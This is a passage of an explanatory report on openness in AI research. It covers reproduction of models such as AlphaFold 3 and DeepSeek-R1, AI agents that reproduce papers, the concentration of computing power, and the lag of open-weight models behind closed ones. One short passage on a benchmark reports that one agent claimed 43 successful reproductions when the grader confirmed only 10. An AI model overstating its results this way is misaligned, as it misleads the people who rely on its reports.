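A similar contest exists for the smallest GPT-2. In May 2024, Karpathy's earlier program llm.c could train it in 90 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 chips (Willison, 2024). According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, that was equivalent to 45 minutes on newer H100s, and volunteers cut the time to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. Many of the latest improvements, according to the post, exist only in the volunteers' shared code and not in papers.

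METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. It warns against reading too much into them, because training a 124-million-parameter model on eight chips probably differs a lot from training one a thousand times larger. The records also leave out every idea that someone tried and dropped.

### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in the journal Nature in May 2024. The system predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins joined to other molecules, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs. Scientists could download the code and model of its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, but for AlphaFold 3 DeepMind instead provided pseudocode, which outlines the algorithms but can't be run on a computer, and a website where researchers could make ten predictions a day. The website accepted only certain molecules,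 and researchers could not use it commercially.

Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper for Nature, had repeatedly asked for the code but never received it. He and nine other scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, protested in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They said that it would take months to turn the pseudocode into working code with roughly the same performance, and that the limits on the website might prevent anyone from fully validating the result. The website also ruled out predictions for new drug-like molecules, so outsiders could not test one of the paper's main claims. The scientists accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected that DeepMind was getting the credit for a scientific paper after disclosing about as much as a company announcement would. More than 1,000 scientists eventually signed the letter, according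 to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*.

Magdalena Skipper, Nature's editor in chief, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code, for reasons that can include biosecurity, and then works with the authors on alternatives such as pseudocode.

DeepMind relented soon after the letter appeared and promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It published the code on 11 November 2024 (Goddard, 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*). According to Human Progress' *AI Protein Prediction Tool AlphaFold3 Is Now More Open*, anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academic scientists could get the weights, and they had to apply for them. A year later, DeepMind had still not released the training code; Drug Discovery Online (2025) described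 access as "inference purposes only".

By then outsiders had made good progress towards replacing it. MIT News' *Researchers introduce Boltz-1 open-source model predicting biomolecular structures* describes a global race to build a version that companies could use. The MIT team started with DeepMind's published approach, looked for improvements and kept the ones that raised accuracy most. In *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025) claimed that their model matched AlphaFold 3's accuracy. They had first posted the work in November 2024, six months after DeepMind's paper, and released the code, weights and data under a licence that permits commercial use.

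Other researchers found that the early rebuilds were not quite as good as AlphaFold 3. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, a 2026 review, cites the FoldBench benchmark, on which AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted how an antibody attaches to its target in 47.9% of cases, well ahead of the other models. *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* introduced another open rebuild, RosettaFold-3, and claimed only that it narrowed the gap. In July 2026, *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* still placed Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, slightly below AlphaFold 3. These later results don't necessarily contradict the MIT researchers' claim, because a model can match another on most tests and still do worse on the hardest ones.

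The gap seems to have closed in 2026. In February, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, released Protenix-v1. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports the company's claim that this is the first open-source model to beat AlphaFold 3 with the same training-data cut-off date, model size and computing budget per prediction. In March, the OpenFold Consortium reported that its OpenFold3 was competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most types of prediction, and published the training data. Both are the developers' own assessments. An outside assessment, Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*, found that many earlier claims to match AlphaFold 3 had failed under independent testing, but that Protenix-v2, OpenDDE and ESMFold2 did outperform it. Tamarind has a commercial interest because it runs such models for customers, but its willingness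 to dismiss other open models makes the result more credible.

On that evidence, outsiders took between six months and two years to copy AlphaFold 3, depending on how close a copy has to be. The letter writers were right that pseudocode would leave the field with a great deal of work, and Skipper was right that skilled teams could use it. Those teams had unusual advantages, however. The main training data was already public. OpenFold3 was trained on more than 300,000 published experimental structures, along with predicted structures that the consortium generated. Protenix-v1 has only 368 million parameters, about a quarter as many as GPT-2. The field had also done this before, because AlphaFold 2 came without training code and the OpenFold project had rebuilt it from scratch.

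DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs uses AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. Early in 2026 it announced a proprietary model that was substantially better at predicting how proteins interact, according to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* (2026).

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released much more with R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, along with a paper on how it trained the model with reinforcement learning. In the main part of that process, the model attempted maths and programming problems, software checked the answers, and training made the approaches that led to correct answers more likely. DeepSeek did not release the problems, the worked examples also used in training, or the training code.

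Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, confirmed the basic idea by using reinforcement learning to teach a small model a number puzzle for about $30. Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project to rebuild the missing data and code. Its team used R1 to generate solutions to large numbers of problems, then trained small models on the solutions, a form of distillation. By May 2025 it had roughly matched one of the small models that DeepSeek had produced in the same way. Because R1's weights were public, the team could use it to generate a substitute for some of the data that DeepSeek had not released.

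Reinforcement learning at a larger scale was harder. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied DeepSeek's published algorithm to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 30 points on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, while DeepSeek had reported 47 for its own run on the same base model. The researchers reached 50 after making four changes to the procedure, and published their code and data. So DeepSeek's paper and weights had not been enough to reproduce its result, but a strong team could develop its own method of reaching it within a couple of months. None of these projects repeated the training of R1 itself, which is about twenty times larger than the Qwen model.

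### What full openness adds

Some labs publish nearly everything, so readers have little to guess. Lambert's examples include BLOOM, which the volunteer project BigScience released in July 2022; EleutherAI's Pythia models, from April 2023; and Olmo 3, a reasoning model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2025. EleutherAI and Ai2 also publish checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

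Researchers elsewhere have used these materials to answer questions that they could not have answered with the finished weights alone. Razeghi and colleagues, in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), gave arithmetic problems to EleutherAI's earlier models and counted how often each number appeared in the training text. The models did far better with common numbers than with rare ones, by more than 70 percentage points in some cases, which suggests that some of their apparent skill at arithmetic was closer to memory. With only the weights, the researchers could have measured the models' accuracy but could not have linked it to how often the numbers appeared in the training text.

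Checkpoints let researchers study how a model changes during training. For *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of Ai2's OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, so the extra training had made the model harder to adapt. Without Ai2's checkpoints, the researchers would have had to pay for the original training themselves to learn this.

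Published data also makes later copies cheaper. The Brown team released the text it had collected for its copy of GPT-2, and bkkaggle was using that text within a year. The OpenFold Consortium's data may also lower costs for biologists who want to train a different kind of model on protein structures.

### AI agents that reproduce papers

Reproducing a paper takes so long mainly because somebody has to write code, install software, read error messages and try again. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, can increasingly do this work.

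*PaperBench* (2025) was an early test of how well agents can reproduce published research. It gave them 20 papers from a 2024 conference, without the authors' code, and graded their attempts against detailed marking schemes. The papers' authors helped to write those schemes, and the acknowledgements thank them for clarifying their methods and sharing additional materials, so even the people who set the test needed more than the papers. A cheaper version grades the code without running it, as *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) explains, so an agent can do well on it without reproducing any result. The CORE-Bench benchmark instead gives agents working code to rerun. Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models have effectively mastered this task.

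RECLAIM tests whether AI agents can reproduce published results. It takes one result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers and sets how closely an agent must match it and how much computing time the agent can use. Four agents received each paper and whatever its authors had released. Another AI model graded each attempt from the logs, since agents' own reports are unreliable. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43 successes, but the grader confirmed 10 of its runs.

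The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and weights. The best rate was 27% for papers missing the weights and 15% for papers missing the code. With only about 33 papers in each group and one attempt per agent, the difference between 41% and 27% could be due to chance. The drop for papers without code is more reliable, because all four agents had their lowest rate on those papers. In 58 of the 73 successful runs, the agent ran the authors' own main program.

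These figures are probably lower than what the best current systems could achieve, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini due to their cost. They also note that the figures could be too high, since the agents may have seen the released code during training. In 76 of the 400 runs, an agent followed the method faithfully and still missed the target. Nobody had reproduced the papers by hand on the same machines, so the cause could be the agent, random variation or the paper itself.

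The agents' mistakes were often lapses of judgement. The most common one, in 63 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed runs used only 29% of their allotted computing time on average, so lack of time wasn't the problem. An experienced researcher would normally test each component before starting a full run, and the successful agents did this too when they had to rebuild a method. This is close to what Li and colleagues mean by somatic knowledge, and they have tried to supply it. Their system, PaperRepro, repeatedly runs and repairs its code and borrows from the code of related papers. On 40 recent papers, its versions came within about 10% of the performance of the authors' code on average. That isn't directly comparable with RECLAIM's success rates, but it suggests that agents do better when they can draw on other people's published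 code.

### Who gains if copying becomes cheap

Small research groups have the most obvious reason to welcome these agents. A confirmed reproduction in RECLAIM cost $66 on average, including failed attempts. The strongest of the four agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is an open-weight model that Salunkhe and colleagues ran on a university cluster. A group with a few good chips and no specialist engineers could therefore check or reuse far more published work than before, without a closed lab's permission. However, RECLAIM covered only small experiments. It used the cheapest one that supported each paper's main claim and excluded anything that needed more than 96 hours on an H100 chip.

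Large labs can read the same papers and run more agents. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes how the company let OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work for two weeks on one version of the GPT-2 contest, where the aim is to train the model in as few steps as possible. The agents made about 10,000 runs and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, using around 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. At the $3 an hour that nanochat quotes for the older H100, those hours would cost about $42,000, nearly as much as OpenAI's original training run for GPT-2. Prime Intellect had idle chips to use, which most volunteers in the contest presumably did not.

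Easier copying could also lead labs to publish less. If an agent can reproduce a method in an afternoon, the head start that Bostrom described shrinks, and a company gives away more by publishing. Labs that sell access to their models would then have a stronger reason to withhold code in particular, since agents do much worse without it. University researchers would have less reason to withhold code because they need other people to use and cite their work. Agents might then make academic research much easier to reproduce, while companies publish less about the methods behind the strongest commercial models.

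## Computing power and who can build the next model

Even if every lab published its methods and AI agents made them easy to copy, a lab would still need chips to train the next leading model. Unlike an algorithm, a chip can be used by only one lab at a time. Publication doesn't redistribute chips, so how much each lab benefits from it depends on the hardware that lab already has.

### Bostrom's argument about hardware

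Bostrom argued in 2017 that if all developers have the same algorithms, or even the same source code, the main remaining differences between them are in computing power and data. More developers could then build something close to the most advanced AI, but those with the most hardware would have an advantage. Because money buys hardware, openness would tie influence over AI more closely to the wealth and power that people and governments already have.

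He didn't mean this as a criticism of openness. A breakthrough in algorithms depends partly on luck and can happen inside one lab. Computing power, he thought, was "fairly widely distributed", including between countries, and governments could control it to some extent. He thought a single company or small group was more likely to make a decisive discovery than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power. Openness might therefore appeal to people who would rather leave AI to existing governments, elites and ordinary citizens, in proportion to their current power, than to one lucky lab. He found data harder to assess, because companies owned many important datasets and many others were public.

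Bostrom also described a situation in which openness helps small groups. Building advanced AI may take several separate discoveries. A lab that works in complete isolation has to make all of them itself, which favours labs with many researchers. If everyone shares their discoveries and only one is missing, a small group might make it, and could then build the system if hardware is already plentiful.

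A simple model in his notes shows why the number of missing ideas matters. Suppose a project needs *k* ideas. A lone researcher has probability *p* of finding each one in the time available, and so probability *p*ᵏ of finding them all. A team has a higher probability *q* of finding each idea, so it is (*q*/*p*)ᵏ times as likely to succeed. As an invented example, suppose a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding each idea and a team of ten has a 63% chance. If the project needs three ideas, the team is about 290 times as likely to succeed. If other people have already published two of them, the team is only about 6.6 times as likely to succeed. In that case, the chance that at least one of ten people working separately will succeed is the same as the team's.

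Bostrom thought the effect of openness would depend on whether hardware or ideas limited AI progress, and in 2017 he considered it unclear which did.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are also invented. Suppose a lab's effective compute, meaning how much useful training it can do, is its hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. A large lab has 100 units of hardware and ordinary algorithms with an efficiency of 1. A small lab has 10 units of hardware, but its algorithms have an efficiency of 20.

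| | Large lab | Small lab |
|---|---|---|
| Small lab keeps its algorithms secret | 1 × 100 = 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| Small lab publishes them | 20 × 100 = 2,000 | 20 × 10 = 200 |

The small lab can still train the same model after publishing, but it goes from having twice the large lab's effective compute to having a tenth of it, which is the ratio of their hardware. The effective compute of a university group with one unit of hardware and ordinary algorithms would also rise, from 1 to 20, but would still be a hundredth of the large lab's.

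The example assumes that the large lab can copy the algorithms immediately and did not already have equally good ones. Copying can take months or years, as it did with AlphaFold 3. If the large lab had already found equally good algorithms and kept them secret, publication would leave it at 2,000 and help only the labs that were behind. A small lab that cares about broad access therefore has more reason to publish an idea if it thinks the leaders already know it.

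### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of any improvement in efficiency, whether it comes from better algorithms or cheaper chips. The access effect lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can reach it. The performance effect increases the performance available on a given budget, so the biggest spenders improve as well. The distinction comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to the amount of data needed for training.

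The access effect can be very large. Training a system to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz and colleagues expect new capabilities to spread similarly, with large investors reaching them first, smaller companies able to afford them later, and individuals eventually able to as well. By then, the large investors will have used the same improvements to train better models.

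Smaller developers can catch up completely on tasks where performance has an upper limit. Software could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending more on that problem gains almost nothing. In stock trading or litigation, by contrast, a slightly better system can consistently beat its opponent, so a small lead stays valuable. Openness is therefore more likely to equalise access to AI for routine tasks than for competitive ones.

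Pilz and colleagues point out that AI companies' investment in computing power rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the companies that already spent the most, whereas the simplest version of this account assumes that everyone's spending stays constant. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. The leading labs also publish fewer of their own advances than they used to, so smaller labs get only some of the efficiency improvements, while the leaders get nearly all of them.

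### How much computation a model takes

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations. A common rule gives a good estimate from two figures that developers of open models often publish:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Hugging Carbon* (2026) credits this approximation to OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws, formulas for how models improve with size, data and computation. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to correct the weights. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, *UberWeb* (2026) counts only the active parameters.

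Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a fully open model, in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The project's report, *Apertus* (2025), gives a more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7% higher.

xAI's closed model Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the research institute Epoch AI. That is roughly 80 times the computation used to train Apertus, which came out the same year, 2025.

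| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Grok 4 used about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 700 times as much |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 290 times as much |
| Fully open model in training, October 2026 | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 200 times as much |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 80 times as much |

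The model still in training, which *Project Greenhouse* (2026) mentions, is a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters. Training it takes less computation than training Apertus 70B because each token passes through only 23 billion of those parameters. The table also shows a gap in training computation between models that anyone can download. Alibaba used more than twice as much computation to train its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the Swiss team used for its model of the same size.

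Estimates for closed models are much less certain than those for open ones. Epoch AI labels some of its figures, including Claude Opus 4's, "Speculative", and a lab may have trained a model with more compute than Grok 4 without outsiders knowing. The general trend is clearer. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate an 80-fold gap equals a little under three years of growth. This fits with Pilz and colleagues' account that GPT-4 became the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, since Apertus was trained with less than that two years later.

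More computation doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspect xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its rivals had. This is good evidence that ideas still matter for the most advanced models, though labs also need hardware to find those ideas. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for research and experiments, and less for final training runs. The rule leaves those experiments out, so it understates what a new competitor would need.

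Some useful models take far less computation. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the original AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. This helps explain why university groups and small companies have been able to rebuild its successors. In fields like this, a lab that publishes its methods and data enables others to build the next model.

### Who owns and uses AI chips

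Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the largest share, largely because it designs its own chips. These figures are incomplete because they cover chips from only five manufacturers and exclude any smuggled into China. Even so, they make Bostrom's premise of a fairly wide distribution look doubtful for AI chips, since a small group of companies owns most of the hardware, although no single company does.

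Many of these chips are used by companies that don't own them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies. Epoch AI therefore also estimates how much computing power each leading lab uses for research, training and serving customers. It gives these estimates in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed as the chips being counted.

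| Lab | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

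OpenAI's total grew roughly 17-fold in two years, from about 103,000 at the end of 2023. OpenAI's example also shows that a lab can reach the frontier without owning chips if it can pay to use them. In May 2026 Epoch AI noted that there was still a lot of AI computing power the top labs were not using, though it thought their share might grow much larger within a few years. A well-funded newcomer could therefore rent what it needs for now. This supports Bostrom's view that money and computing power are largely interchangeable, but renting is little help to a lab without money.

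Chinese companies have released many of the strongest open-weight models with much less hardware than the world leader. China has around 11% of the world's AI computing power, measured by electricity use, according to Epoch AI data cited in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A developer evidently doesn't need the biggest share of the hardware to build a very capable model, but these are still large companies with far more chips than a university.

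Pilz and colleagues cite earlier research that calls the widening gap between industry and universities a "compute divide". This divide affects even the study of AI progress, because academics who want to know how methods perform at large scale often have to extrapolate from small experiments.

### Whether published ideas help small labs as much as large ones

In the worked example, publication multiplies every lab's effective compute by the same amount. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether real improvements behave like this. It starts from an earlier estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000.

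The researchers first took a small transformer and swapped its modern components for older ones, one at a time, to see how much extra computation it needed. Most of the modern components had each improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested came to a factor of 7.9. Adding other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

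In a comparison of transformers with LSTMs, the older architecture they replaced, at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of training. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extending the trend to typical 2023 computing budgets gave a factor of 352. Developers also learned to increase data and parameters equally as their budgets grew, instead of putting most of the extra computation into larger models. This added a factor of about 3.7 at the same scale.

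With smaller improvements included, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold at 2023 budgets. At the scale of their smaller experiments, the gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give over ten years. Google and DeepMind had published the two most important ideas for anyone to use, but if the estimates are right, developers with large budgets got much more from them than developers with small ones.

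Access to hardware may also affect who finds such ideas. A method that works much better at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test, so a lab with little hardware might discard it. That weakens Bostrom's scenario in which a small group supplies the last missing idea, because the group might need a lot of hardware to recognise the idea.

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than Apertus 70B, so a small error in the trend would greatly change the extrapolated figures. The researchers also didn't test different training datasets or anything introduced after 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000 estimate, looked for improvements of this kind too and found their effect negligible. However, it analysed published results from many models, and newer models tended to have both better algorithms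 and more computation, so the two effects are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues' controlled comparison seems like better evidence on this question, despite its small size.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their main finding but suggests another explanation for it. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large budgets because budgets were growing. If so, researchers with small budgets might find different methods if they looked for them. Volunteers competing to train the smallest version of GPT-2 have made its training about 19 times faster on comparable chips, which is some evidence for this. But part of that speedup came from running the same arithmetic faster, and nobody knows how much of the rest would carry over to large models.

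The same paper offers an extreme formula in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Under this formula, a lab benefits from better algorithms only up to the limit set by its hardware. With the invented numbers from the worked example, the small lab reaches 10 × 10 = 100, because it can't make full use of its own discovery, and the large lab also starts at 100. After publication, the large lab reaches 20 × 100 = 2,000 and the small lab stays at 100, so the gap is 20 to 1 instead of the 10 to 1 in the worked example.

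### Public supercomputers

If publication spreads ideas but not hardware, governments could supply the hardware. Switzerland has tried this with the language model Apertus. In *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips.

Training the 70-billion-parameter model took about three months and 6 million chip-hours, on up to 4,096 chips at a time. The engineers had to adapt a machine designed for many kinds of science, including weather and climate research. Slow storage delayed training until they moved the data to faster drives. When the team checked which websites had opted out of data collection, internet providers mistook the traffic for a cyberattack. Coles and colleagues published these details partly to help other public centres,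 so some of the tacit knowledge that companies usually keep private is now available to anyone.

Alps is still tiny by the standards of the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, which is about 65 times that of Alps if each GH200 counts as one H100. New Carlisle has enough chips to do the Apertus run's 6 million chip-hours of work in under nine hours, although in practice nobody could spread the run efficiently over so many. A run as large as Grok 4's would occupy the whole of Alps for nearly five years at the efficiency of the Apertus run.

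In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computing power from government agencies and companies. In the European Union, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys and runs supercomputers with European countries. Both share their machines among many projects, so a team training a large model can use only part of the total. Coles and colleagues describe Alps as one of Europe's largest systems for open science, so it is unlikely that any other European public machine is close to the size of the New Carlisle data centre. Epoch AI estimates that data centre's capital cost at $35 billion.

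Public computing power can still achieve things that the market neglects. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) asked bilingual people to rate translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of the Swiss national language Romansh. The new 8-billion-parameter Apertus scored 77 out of 100, compared with 3.5 for EuroLLM 22B, a larger European model, and zero for Ministral 3 8B, from the French company Mistral. The raters came from the team and its professional contacts, but they didn't know which model had produced which translation, and the difference is too large to be explained by taste. Xu and colleagues also report that the new Apertus follows instructions better than any model they compared it with, including open-weight ones. But they acknowledge that fully open models in general still trail open-weight models in capability, and Alibaba's models were still better than Apertus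 overall at understanding images.

On this evidence, a public supercomputer can give a country a useful model it fully controls and give researchers one they can study in detail. Training a model that competes with the best closed ones would take a much larger investment.

### Cheaper training and released weights

Supporters of openness can reply that the hardware barrier is temporary because training keeps getting cheaper. The cost of matching GPT-2 fell from $43,000 to $48 in seven years. In 2022, two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the original price. Both are examples of the access effect, and they make it reasonable to expect that small organisations will eventually be able to train models as capable as today's best.

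The wait for costs to fall could still be long. If the cost of a training run fell by a factor of 2.5 every year, as Andrej Karpathy calculated for GPT-2, it would take almost five years before a run that cost 80 times as much as Apertus could be repeated for what Apertus cost. At the rate Mosaic's claim implies, it would take nearly four. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the leading labs would by then be using hundreds of times as much as they do now.

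Pilz and colleagues point out that developers can get around the barrier more quickly by starting from published weights, because they don't need to repeat the training behind them. For Apertus 1.5, the Swiss team took the weights of its 70-billion-parameter model and trained them on another 2 trillion tokens. By the rule, this took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 13% of the original run. Any other group with enough hardware could have done the same, because the earlier weights are public.

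Developers who build on another lab's weights depend on that lab for the original training, which is the expensive part. The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 and published the data, code and methods for the training it added. This let other researchers repeat and improve that stage, but not Meta's original training.

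## How far released models trail the leading closed ones

The best open-weight models have usually been somewhat worse than the best closed ones. Researchers express the difference as a lag, the time it takes for the first open-weight model to match a closed model's capability. Recent estimates range from two to eight months, partly because researchers use different tests and count the same dates in different ways.

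### Counting the days

The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score on a capability scale and an open-weight model doing so. The scale can be a single test or an index that combines many. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag with an index from the company Artificial Analysis. On 4 November 2026, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 64 days earlier.

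By 3 December, Raschka put the lag at 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the meantime. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, so its average over time is longer than the lag at release. If each new best open-weight model is 64 days behind at release and is surpassed after four months, the lag climbs to about 186 days before each new release and averages about 125.

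The measured lag depends even more on whether one counts back from an open model's release or forward from a closed model's. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, closed models had reached its level only 71 days earlier, by Raschka's count. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a coding test called WeirdML, counts forward from GPT-4 and finds that it took more than a year for an open-weight model, the same Llama, to match it. Both figures can be right, because Llama 3.1 was better than GPT-4 on Raschka's index. The longer figure is how long people had to wait for a model like GPT-4 that they could download.

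Both methods can measure a lag only after an open-weight model has matched the closed model's score. The best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's index, and nobody knows when an open-weight model will match it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a similar example from June. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but by the time GLM-5.2 did, the best closed model was at 60.

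### Current estimates

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag in general ability, using its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

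The four-month figure depends on what counts as catching up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. It treats an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. Requiring the open-weight model's main score to be higher would have given a lag of six months. The average gap was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models about eight and a half months apart, so four months seems to understate the gap.

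Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months in September. It used METR's measurements of task length, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction. Its chief technology officer has also called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Still, the result is close to Epoch AI's, which uses a different scale.

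The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag only for cyberattack skills. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. The seven-month figure comes from longer simulated attacks. One of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because there were fewer of them than short tasks, and because a model may stall from difficulty sustaining a long plan rather than a lack of cyber skill.

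Two later results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are at the longer end of AISI's range. In October, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on an index of cyber skills. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a test of visual and spatial reasoning. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

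*State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds et al., 2026), published on 30 November by Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, gives a shorter estimate. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Hugging Face报告*, 2026), the report puts the lag at two to five months, based on a composite leaderboard called AI World. Hugging Face benefits from interest in open models, though that doesn't make the leaderboard wrong.

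| Source | Date or model | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 with a stricter match |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, released April 2026 | Five subjects, including cyber skills and mathematics | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Task length | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
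| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Hugging Face, as 凤凰网 reports | November 2026 | Composite leaderboard | 2 to 5 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months, or 2 at release |

### How the choice of test affects the result

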